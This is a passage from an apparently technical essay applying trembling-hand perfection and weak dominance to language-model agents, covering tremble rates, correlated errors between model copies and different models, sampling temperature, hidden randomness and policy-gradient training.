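Counting more of the world's traffic changes little. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March, according to official monitoring data reported in Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026). That is about three times the volume of Google's APIs. Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Exponential View that the world uses more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month. At one chance per 1,000 tokens, an action with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would then happen about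 once in three years, while an action with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ would still in practice never happen.

Agent 1's payoff depends on the records it receives, and it may receive far fewer. At 10,000 records a day, an error with probability 10⁻⁶ per record arrives about every 100 days, and one with probability 10⁻¹⁵ about every 270 million years.

An error can be possible even if tests never show it. If an operator sees no malformed records in N independent tests, the tremble rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. So 300 clean tests are compatible with an error rate of 1%, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests. Joshi and colleagues warn that deterministic tests underestimate rare dangerous outputs, which appear only when evaluators draw many samples and vary the prompts.

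An analyst with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular bad string by multiplying its token probabilities, without waiting for it to appear. Adding up the chances of a list of strings that produce the same action gives a lower bound on the action's probability, since the list is bound to leave some out.

### The reply that any positive probability is enough

A game theorist could reply that the size of these numbers doesn't affect whether an equilibrium is perfect. Selten's minimum probabilities go to zero, so 10⁻⁶⁰ works as well as 10⁻⁶. The definition still applies even if agent 2's decoder gives an action a probability of exactly zero, because the analyst adds the trembles to the game. The equilibrium in which agent 1 skips the check and agent 2 sends good records therefore fails Selten's test whatever software agent 2 runs on.

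That is a sound defence of perfection as a standard for judging equilibria. But it doesn't help predict what trained agents do, because a learner that adjusts to its rewards responds only to what it samples. At a tremble rate of 10⁻¹⁵, even if agent 1 skips the check in a billion training episodes, only about one training run in a million would contain a malformed record. Averaged over all possible runs, the rewards push agent 1 towards checking, as the theory predicts, but a developer carries out only one run or a few.

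A larger loss doesn't solve this problem. If the penalty for an unchecked malformed record were 10¹⁵ points, the expected loss from skipping the check would be one point per episode, but the penalty would still not occur in nearly every training run.

Agent 1 could still check because it has read about corrupted databases and believes something may go wrong. The tremble is then in agent 1's beliefs, as in Hillas and Kohlberg's definition of admissible rationality, and doesn't depend on how agent 2 samples its tokens.

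## Whether sampling errors are independent

An analyst can use the ordinary tremble rate to calculate agent 1's expected loss only if the two agents err independently. The sampler's random numbers are independent, but the token probabilities depend on the model's context (the instructions, documents and earlier text it has been given). Two agents that read the same confusing document may therefore both be likely to err.

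Statisticians call this conditional independence. The two errors are independent within any one context, but they can still be strongly related across contexts.

### Two copies of one model

Suppose two copies of a model each read the month from the same source document. In 99% of documents the date is clear and neither copy makes a mistake. In the other 1% the date is ambiguous (e.g. 03/04/2026), and each copy gets the month wrong half the time.

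Each copy errs on average in 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of documents. If their errors were independent, both copies would err in 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of documents, or one in 40,000. But they actually err together in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of documents, or one in 400, a hundred times as often.

When a document's date is ambiguous, the two copies err independently. But errors occur only on ambiguous documents, so for someone who doesn't know which documents are ambiguous, seeing one copy err raises the chance that the other also errs from 0.5% to 50%.

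The random draws can be dependent too. If an operator gives both copies the same prompt and the same seed, and the software introduces no other variation, the copies produce identical text. They then err together in 0.5% of documents, twice as often as with separate seeds.

### What skipping costs when errors go together

In the validation game, let x(c) be the probability that agent 1 skips the check in context c, and let y(c) be the probability that agent 2 sends a malformed record in that context. With separate draws, both happen with probability x(c) · y(c). The expected loss is L times the average of this product over all contexts.

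The covariance of x and y is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ), where x̄ and ȳ are the two agents' mean rates. Multiplying out the brackets shows that it equals the average of xy minus x̄ȳ. The expected loss is therefore

L · (x̄ȳ + Cov(x, y)).

The covariance is positive if agent 1 tends to skip in the contexts where agent 2 tends to err, and negative if agent 1 tends to skip in other contexts. It is zero if trembles are independent, as Selten assumes.

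Suppose 5% of jobs involve ambiguous dates. Agent 2 sends a malformed record in 20% of those jobs and never in the others, so its average rate is 1%. Agent 1 skips the check in 5% of all jobs. The table compares three ways those skips could be spread across jobs, assuming there are 10,000 jobs a day and each malformed record that goes in unchecked costs $50.

| When agent 1 skips | Covariance | Chance of an unchecked malformed record | Cost per day |
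|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often in all jobs | 0 | 0.0005 | $250 |
| In every job with an ambiguous date, and no others | 0.0095 | 0.01 | $5,000 |
| Only in jobs with clear dates | −0.0005 | 0 | $0 |

The two agents' average rates are the same in every row. With these averages, the second row gives the highest possible cost and the third row the lowest, so an analyst who knows only the averages can't tell whether skipping costs $5,000 a day or nothing.

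In the third row, agent 1's behaviour is still weakly dominated by always checking, but it loses nothing because agent 1 skips the check only where agent 2 never errs. Agent 1 can do this without seeing the record if it has a clue, such as the format of the source document. A learner that adjusts to its rewards would get no signal to stop. The habit would start to reduce agent 1's reward if an operator replaced agent 2 with a model that also errs on clear dates.

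Full support changes this very little. If agent 2's error rate on clear dates is one in a billion instead of zero, skipping in the third row has a positive expected cost, but it is less than a hundredth of a cent per day.

### Repeated draws from one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how far errors are related within and across contexts. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate roughly. Each model answered each question about 350 times, for a total of 2.51 million answers. An answer's error is the number of powers of ten by which it misses the true value, and Fortuna and Bertalanič split it into

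e = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error that all its answers to one question have in common, and u is the remainder, which belongs to a single draw.

For a given question, the remainders of two answers were almost uncorrelated, as independent sampling would produce, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032 depending on the model. Across questions, however, the total errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For the two copies with ambiguous dates, that correlation is about 0.5.

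Averaging many answers therefore helps very little. If N answers have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ at 0.906, thirty answers are worth 1.1. Teams of thirty reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had also been unbiased on each question. Raising the sampling temperature changed a team's error by about 1% at most.

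The wording of the prompt is part of the context too. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. When they compared each answer only with the average for its question, errors from the same run had correlations of up to 0.65. These correlations disappeared when they compared each answer with the average for its question and run.

Most of these errors are systematic rather than random slips. If a model is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in every draw, its typical answer is wrong, and greedy decoding would probably repeat the error. But if agent 2 always misreads a rare kind of document, its errors look like occasional slips to agent 1.

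Repeated attempts at mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an account of a mathematics competition for AI systems, reports that a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the seed. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not help in this competition.

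Within one context, multiplying the agents' individual rates does give their joint rate. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two players running on GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors at a temperature of 1. They ran 100 separate games with each of seven prompts and took precautions against the service returning stored replies instead of new draws. Players who chose each move with equal probability would tie in a third of games, but these tied in 46% to 79%.

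A shared preference for rock explains nearly all of this apparent coordination. With the basic prompt, the players chose rock 79% of the time, paper 13% and scissors 9%. Two independent players with those frequencies would tie in 65% of games (0.79² + 0.13² + 0.09²), and the players actually tied in 68%. When the prompt told them to choose randomly, they chose rock 90% of the time. Independent players would then tie in 82% of games, and the players actually tied in 79%.

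### Tokens that decide what follows

A long output requires thousands of random draws, so one might expect the luck to even out. But most of those draws have nearly certain outcomes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, examined more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B produced at a temperature of 1 while reasoning about competition mathematics. At each position they calculated the entropy,

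H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. About half of the positions had an entropy below 0.01. In a choice between two tokens, that means the less likely one comes up about once in 800 draws. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60/40 choice.

Tokens at these uncertain positions are called forking tokens because they often start a new line of reasoning. Typical examples are "however", "suppose" and "wait". Low-entropy tokens tend to complete a word, a formula or a piece of code. When the experimenters set separate temperatures for the two groups, the model's scores fell more when they lowered the temperature for forking tokens than when they lowered it for low-entropy tokens. Raising the temperature for low-entropy tokens could turn the output into nonsense.

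Some uncertain tokens don't affect the result, since many alternatives differ only in wording. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a method for finding the tokens that do. The method replaces a token with a probable alternative, samples many continuations from each version, and compares the final outcomes. The paper's hypothesis is that most replacements change only surface features, but a single replacement can change the outcome substantially.

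One early token can determine a whole course of action because the model computes every later probability from text that includes that token. Suppose agent 2 converts batches of 50 records with dates like 03/04/2026, where the month comes first. Before converting each batch, it writes down whether the month or the day comes first. It writes "month" with probability 0.9 and "day" with probability 0.1, then reads every date in the batch that way.

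If the wrong reading spoils every record in a batch, each record has a 10% chance of being malformed, but 90% of batches contain no errors. If errors occurred independently at the same rate, only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of batches would contain none. Once agent 2 has chosen the wrong reading, it may give each wrong month a probability close to 1, so an analyst who looked only at the tokens for the months would miss the earlier draw that caused the errors.

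In this example, agent 1 can check the first record of each batch and skip the other 49 if the first is well formed. It then skips 88% of all checks without ever writing a malformed record to the database. Skipping is still weakly dominated, but it does no harm here because of how the errors cluster.

Truncation can make the remaining errors more clustered. Top-p at 0.95 or min-p at 0.1 removes stray tokens where the model is nearly certain, but keeps both options where their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

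### Errors that lead to more errors

An error can also make later errors more likely when no single decision links them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and state the result. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

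If errors were independent and accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, a model would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models tested, was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below an even chance within 15 turns, as its accuracy per turn declined.

Longer text alone could cause such a decline. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

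Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to produce likely continuations, and text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. The decline over successive turns also appeared at a temperature of zero, so it doesn't require random sampling.

Qwen3 models did not show the effect when thinking was switched on, so that they reasoned in text before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Removing older turns also helped models without thinking, while telling them to verify their previous answers had mixed results.

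The task is artificial, and real agents can fail in many more ways. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of them, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in these tasks was correct.

Suppose agent 2's error rate is 1% until it sends its first malformed record and 10% after that. It then sends an average of about 4.3 malformed records in a run of 100. About 37% of runs contain none, whereas about 1% would if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate of 4.3%. Using the average rate therefore overstates the loss from skipping the check before the first malformed record and understates it afterwards.

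### Recovery from errors

An error doesn't have to cause further errors if an agent notices and corrects it, but whether agents do so varies widely. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the text contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction.

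In one of their examples, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

A language model made the annotations in this study. The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves in successful ones. *When to Intervene?* (2026) is more encouraging. It examined 613 pairs of earlier and later errors and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later ones without help. When both errors were of the same type, agents recovered from 76.0% of the later ones.

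Full recovery from errors was also associated with completing the whole task. Among 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, because easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely.

*ReflectPO* (2026) found that agents running on the smaller model Qwen3-8B recovered from errors much less often. These agents corrected 18.74% of their erroneous steps, and corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any.

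Recovery is also a form of dependence, but it makes errors less harmful. If 1% of agent 2's drafts are malformed and it repairs 56.8% of them before sending, the tremble rate falls to 0.43%. With the lower recovery rate of 18.74%, it falls only to 0.81%. If agent 1 has already written the record to the database, a correction may come too late.

### Errors that different models have in common

Agents that run on different models have different weights and separate random draws, but their developers may have trained them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared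 with 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. So replacing two weak models with two strong ones may reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and attributed this partly to tempting wrong options.

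How often models fail on the same questions has to be measured separately from how often they agree on a wrong answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured shared failures with nine models acting as judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family nor prompt style nor training seed was enough to explain their shared errors.

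These results don't prove that shared training data causes the errors to coincide. If an item is hard for every model, their errors will coincide even if they were trained on entirely different text, just as the two copies err together on ambiguous dates. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models, and they say that shared knowledge, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all contribute.

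Studies of forecasting also report high correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that the average correlation between six models' squared errors rose from 0.42 for events before their training data ended to 0.62 for later ones. These correlations don't necessarily show that the models make the same mistakes, because in both studies the models' errors depend partly on the same unpredictable outcome. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake.

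Different models also give similar responses when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. They scored how similar pairs of responses were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. At a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, the average similarity of one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

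Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as their baseline, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used responses that answered the same request with different ideas, which had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Some excess similarity remained, but it is hard to say how unusual it is without a sample of human responses. Changing the prompt also increased the measured diversity. Neither study measured errors, so their results only suggest that agents may favour the same actions.

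Common errors matter most in the validation game if a language model performs the check. Suppose agent 2 and the checker are the two copies from the earlier example, and the checker reads the month from the source document again and reports any disagreement to a person. Agent 2 makes mistakes only when the date is ambiguous, and in those cases the checker makes the same mistake half the time, so it catches only 50% of the malformed records. A checker with the same average error rate but independent errors would catch 99.5%, so common errors roughly halve the benefit of checking.

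A different model would be a better checker if it made its errors on different documents. If it misread ambiguous dates only 10% of the time, it would catch 90% of agent 2's errors. But simply combining models has brought limited gains. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams built from a single model, and no mixture was better than the most accurate model. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

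## How much randomness is left at low temperature and in deployed agents

Agent 2 can send a malformed record by chance only if its sampler is still random once deployed. The amount of randomness depends largely on the temperature, and a modest change in temperature can have a very large effect.

### How quickly errors vanish

Suppose a single token decides whether agent 2's record is good, and the wrong token's logit is g lower than the right one's. At temperature T, the odds of drawing the wrong token instead of the right one are then exp(−g/T).

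| Logit gap g | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.018 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

With a logit gap of 10, the odds of sampling the less likely token are about 4.5 in 100,000 at a temperature of 1, 2 in a billion at 0.5 and 4 in 10⁴⁴ at 0.1. An agent that sends 10,000 records a day would send a malformed one about every two days at a temperature of 1 and about every 130 years at 0.5. At 0.1 it would in practice never send one, even if the sampler's arithmetic were exact.

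If an operator lowers agent 2's temperature from 1 to 0.5, each malformed record would have to do about 22,000 times as much damage for agent 1's expected loss from skipping the check to stay the same.

Close choices are much less sensitive to temperature. A logit gap of 0.4 gives roughly a 60/40 choice at T = 1, and even at T = 0.1 the less likely token comes up about 2% of the time. Lowering the temperature therefore removes slips where one token is strongly favoured long before it removes variation where two tokens are almost equally likely.

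In the earlier example of a 200-token record, each token was right with probability 0.999. If the remaining 0.001 belongs to one wrong token at each position, halving the temperature to T = 0.5 cuts the tremble rate from 0.18 to 0.0002. But if the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.4 at even one position, that token alone still makes 31% of the records wrong at the lower temperature.

A lower temperature can also make errors more common. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1 and the right one has 0.4, the wrong token comes up 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and 98% of the time at T = 0.1.

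### Greedy decoding and background temperature

Greedy decoding removes the random draw. For a fixed prompt, agent 2 sends the same record every time, so its error rate is either 0 or 1. If the record is well formed, agent 1 loses nothing by skipping the check, however much damage a malformed record would do. If the record is malformed, agent 1 loses L every time it skips the check, and its reason to check does not depend on trembles.

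A system set to T = 0 can still give different outputs for the same input. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) trace this to how software and hardware carry out the calculations. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on how many requests a server is processing together. Messina and Scotta define the background temperature as the effective temperature that such disturbances produce when the nominal temperature is zero. They propose estimating it by comparison with an ideal reference system, and report pilot experiments on models from the major providers.

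Rounding can reverse the order of two almost equally likely tokens but cannot cause a very unlikely one to be chosen, so a background temperature need not make every action possible. For example, if rounding shifts each logit by at most 0.01, it can change which token ranks first only when the top two logits are within 0.02 of each other. At T = 1, a gap of 0.02 would split the probability between those two tokens about 50.5% to 49.5%.

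A changed token can still lead to a different action later, so near-ties between tokens early in agent 2's reasoning may, depending on the prompt, cause an occasional malformed record at T = 0.

### What operators can set

Operators of some current models cannot choose greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5, the service returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The same rule applied to Claude Opus 4.7. An operator who builds agent 2 on Opus 5 therefore cannot turn off sampling to prevent the agent's mistakes, or make it more random to produce more.

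Users have reported a similar restriction at OpenAI. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user posts code that calls gpt-5-mini and quotes an error message saying that a temperature of 0.2 isn't supported and only the default of 1 is. Another user lists o1, o3 and o4 as model families that also don't accept temperature and top-p settings. These are users' accounts of older models, and the rules for OpenAI's current models may differ.

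A service that accepts only a temperature of 1 may sample from the whole vocabulary or first cut off the least likely tokens, and these two methods can give agent 2 very different error rates. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash through their commercial interfaces, and notes that the providers do not disclose all their sampler settings. An outsider therefore can't verify that a very rare error is possible.

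Whoever runs an open-weight model can set any temperature, including zero, and can turn truncation off, but only that operator can see these settings. If different companies run agents 1 and 2, agent 1's developer may not know whether agent 2 samples at all.

### Temperature and invalid replies

Foster's study comes close to measuring the tremble rate in the validation game, because it required replies in a fixed format and counted the failures. The models played asymmetric matching pennies, in which one player, Row, does better when the two choices match, and the other, Column, does better when they differ. Foster told each model the payoffs and asked it to reply with just the letter of its choice. A reply was invalid if it broke the format, named a letter that wasn't an option, refused to choose or ran past the length limit.

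Three open-weight models answered in this way at temperatures of 0.25 and above, without truncation. Foster began with 3,024 replies per model at each temperature, and stopped raising a model's temperature once more than 5% of them were invalid.

| Temperature | Qwen3.8 27B, invalid | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, invalid | Gemma 4 31B, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
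| 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 3.0% | 10.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 14.6% | not tested | 0.3% |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 13.0% |

Temperature clearly affects how often this kind of error occurs. At 0.5, none of the models gave an invalid reply in the full run of 8,640 replies, which puts the average error rate below about 0.035% with 95% confidence. The rate rises steeply at high temperatures, probably because sampling begins to pick unlikely tokens noticeably often.

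The rate of invalid replies also differs widely between models at the same temperature. At a temperature of 1, nearly one Nemotron reply in 50 was invalid, while Gemma gave none in 8,640 replies. Knowing that an agent samples at a temperature of 1 is therefore little help in estimating its tremble rate.

### Temperature and choices

A valid reply can still be unusual. Foster used 216 versions of the game prompt, varying the payoffs, the player's role, the letters and the order of the options, and collected 40 valid replies to each. Neither player in this game has a dominated action, so unusual choices are not necessarily mistakes, but they indicate how much of the sampler's randomness reaches the action.

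At a temperature of 0.25, the average share of replies that chose a prompt's less common action was 9.3% for Qwen, 18.4% for Nemotron and 1.5% for Gemma. At the highest temperature that kept invalid replies below the limit, it was 31.4% for Qwen, 36.1% for Nemotron and 6.9% for Gemma.

These averages cover prompts that differed widely. Gemma's share was 4.5% at a temperature of 1 and 1.5% at 0.25. If every prompt had produced the same 4.5% share at 1, the softmax formula implies that the share at 0.25 would have been about 1 in 200,000. The remaining randomness came mostly from a few prompts on which Gemma's leading actions were almost equally likely. On 201 of the 216 prompts, Gemma chose the same action in at least 95% of its replies at 0.25.

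Foster found that the randomness added by a higher temperature moved choices towards an even split, whether or not the equilibrium was even. In one case where Column should choose "left" 12.5% of the time, Gemma's share of "left" choices rose from 28.1% to 31.7% as the temperature increased.

In a separate task with no opponent, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter the rest of the time. When the two probabilities were unequal, a model that followed the instruction would have picked the less likely letter in 17.3% of replies on average. Qwen picked it in 1.6% of replies at temperature 0.25 and 19.8% at 1.25. Nemotron's share stayed at about 37%, because it favoured whichever letter the instruction named first, however small the stated probability. Gemma never picked the less likely letter in 23,040 replies at temperatures up to 1.5.

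Reasoning before the answer made choices even more predictable. At a temperature of 1 and with unequal probabilities, Qwen and Gemma picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies. Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of theirs, and Luna in all but 6. The random draws produced different reasoning texts that nearly always ended in the same choice.

One of the stated probabilities was 1%, the tremble rate in most of the validation game's examples. Qwen and Gemma never took the 1% option in 480 attempts each, although a player who followed the instruction would have taken it about five times. When Foster gave them a tool that returned a random number, each took that option 1.0% of the time. An operator who wants an agent to tremble at a known rate can therefore supply the randomness from outside the model.

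Reasoning did not remove the randomness from every decision, and how much remained could depend on the model's role in the game. In matching pennies, when Row's largest prize was four times the base amount, two replies from Luna to the same prompt agreed 96% of the time when it played Row. When it played Column, they agreed only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

### Other games

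Three other experiments varied the temperature and found effects that range from none to substantial.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play a bluffing game against itself, with ten games at each of four temperatures. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other's claim. When the model's number was 3 or less, it bluffed 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1. These rates show no trend, but each has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of 10 points between the lowest and highest temperatures.

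Pechon-Elkins and Chun also point out a problem for analysts who fit a logit model to an agent's choices. If an agent's logits equal its expected payoffs multiplied by some number b, its choices depend only on b/T, where T is the sampling temperature. An agent that responds strongly to payoffs at a high temperature can therefore behave exactly like one that responds weakly at a low temperature. Separating b from T would require access to the logits.

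Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran models from the Qwen 2.5 family at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3. Higher temperatures spread out the first-round contributions in a game where players contribute money to a shared pot. In a game where players choose a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to two thirds of the average, the largest model (32 billion parameters) chose 44.44, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100, at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Teo concludes that temperature widens the spread around a model's usual choice but doesn't produce the mixture of strategies that human players use.

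The smallest change in temperature, from greedy decoding to 0.2, had one of the more visible effects. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information, including two simplified forms of poker, against four opponents each. Under greedy decoding, they found 16 combinations of model, game and opponent, out of 46 that could be assessed, in which the model's action never changed with the state of the game. At a temperature of 0.2, they found 5. A single different sampled action may be enough to remove a combination from the count, so the drop doesn't measure how often the models deviated or whether the deviations were mistakes.

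Kingston and colleagues still had to add trembles themselves. They mixed a small chance of every action into the reference strategy, as Selten did, so that they could score decisions at points that equilibrium play never reaches. They also began each hand with scripted moves to bring the models to those points.

### Errors that do not come from sampling

Agents can also take unintended actions for reasons unrelated to the random draw. In 1,274 of 1,280 turns in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game, the model Kimi K2 used up its limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program running the game entered a claim of 1 for it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, the program entered "defect" for 78% of Kimi K2's turns. Opponents faced these actions as if the model had chosen them.

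Anthropic's guide describes a less extreme fault, in which Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text when a developer turns off its reasoning. In the validation game, writing a call to the checking tool as text would leave the record unchecked.

To the other agent, faults like these are execution errors, and they could make the check worthwhile even if agent 2 decodes greedily. But the softmax formula doesn't give their frequency. A fault in the surrounding program may also occur on every run or on none, so it doesn't ensure that every action is possible.

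### Whether varied prompts can replace sampling noise

A defender of the sampling argument can reply that real agents rarely see the same prompt twice. If agent 2 uses greedy decoding and always misreads a date format that appears in 1% of documents, agent 1 loses as much on average by skipping the check as it would if agent 2 trembled at a rate of 0.01.

John Harsanyi made a similar argument about mixed strategies in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and that only that player knows their current values. Each player then almost always has a single best action, but the choice looks random to the others. Harsanyi showed that in almost all games, the mixed equilibria are limits of this behaviour as the variations shrink, a result economists call purification.

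Purification makes players vary their choices among actions that are tied or nearly tied, but the argument about weak dominance depends on players taking actions that are clearly worse for them. Suppose agent 2 always sends good records, so that skipping and checking tie for agent 1. On each job, checking also brings agent 1 a small private gain or loss, drawn uniformly from −0.001 to 0.001. Agent 1 checks when there is a gain and skips when there is a loss, so from agent 2's perspective each job has a 50% chance of being checked. Sending a malformed record would then lower agent 2's payoff by 0.5 on average, and a private variation of 0.001 in its own payoffs is too small to offset that. Agent 2 therefore never sends a malformed record, and agent 1 skips half the time however small the variations become.

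A language model's errors need not depend on payoffs, so confusing documents can cause mistakes that Harsanyi's small payoff variations cannot. But which mistakes occur then depends on the documents, and if none of them uses the format that agent 2 misreads, that error never happens. Some prompt could probably make agent 2 produce almost any record, for instance by telling it to copy a malformed one, but this matters to agent 1 only if agent 2 receives such a prompt in its work. Under greedy decoding, a thousand different prompts can also produce at most a thousand different records.

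Experiments confirm that a language model can choose the same action when its prompts differ. Kingston and colleagues identified 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which an approximate equilibrium strategy changed its action with the state of the game. In 10 of these, the language model always chose the same action under greedy decoding, even though the prompts described different states.

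Rewording the prompt has equally uneven effects. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the original description of the bluffing game with two plainer ones, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8% to 67% with one and 65% with the other. Claude Haiku's stayed between 58% and 59%. An analyst could not have predicted either result from knowing only that prompts vary.

Foster's data resemble Harsanyi's pattern, in that varying the prompt changed Gemma's choice when the payoffs favoured neither action, but almost never when they favoured one. When matching on either action paid Row the same, Gemma reasoned and then chose the first option in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so Gemma's choices split evenly overall and would have looked random to an observer who didn't know the order. When matching on one action paid Row two or four times as much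 as matching on the other, Gemma chose the better-paid action in more than 99% of replies, whatever the letters or their order.

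## Whether training removes weakly dominated behaviour from language models

Developers often train agents by having a model attempt a task many times, scoring the attempts and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. If agent 1 encounters malformed records during this training, its unchecked writes score slightly worse on average than its checked ones. Whether agent 1 stops skipping the check depends on how large that difference is and how long training lasts.

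### How a score changes the model

In policy-gradient training, each update changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Many current methods sample a group of outputs for the same prompt and calculate each output's advantage as its score minus the group's average score.

Suppose agent 1 makes 16 attempts at a job, and agent 2 samples a new record for each. Agent 1 skips the check in eight attempts, and one of the eight unchecked records is malformed. Fifteen attempts score 1 and one scores 0, so the average is 0.9375. Subtracting the average gives the failed attempt an advantage of −0.9375 and each of the others an advantage of 0.0625. The advantages of the eight skips add up to −0.9375 + 7 × 0.0625 = −0.5, and those of the eight checks add up to 0.5. The update therefore moves agent 1 towards checking, although it also reinforces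 the seven skips that succeeded.

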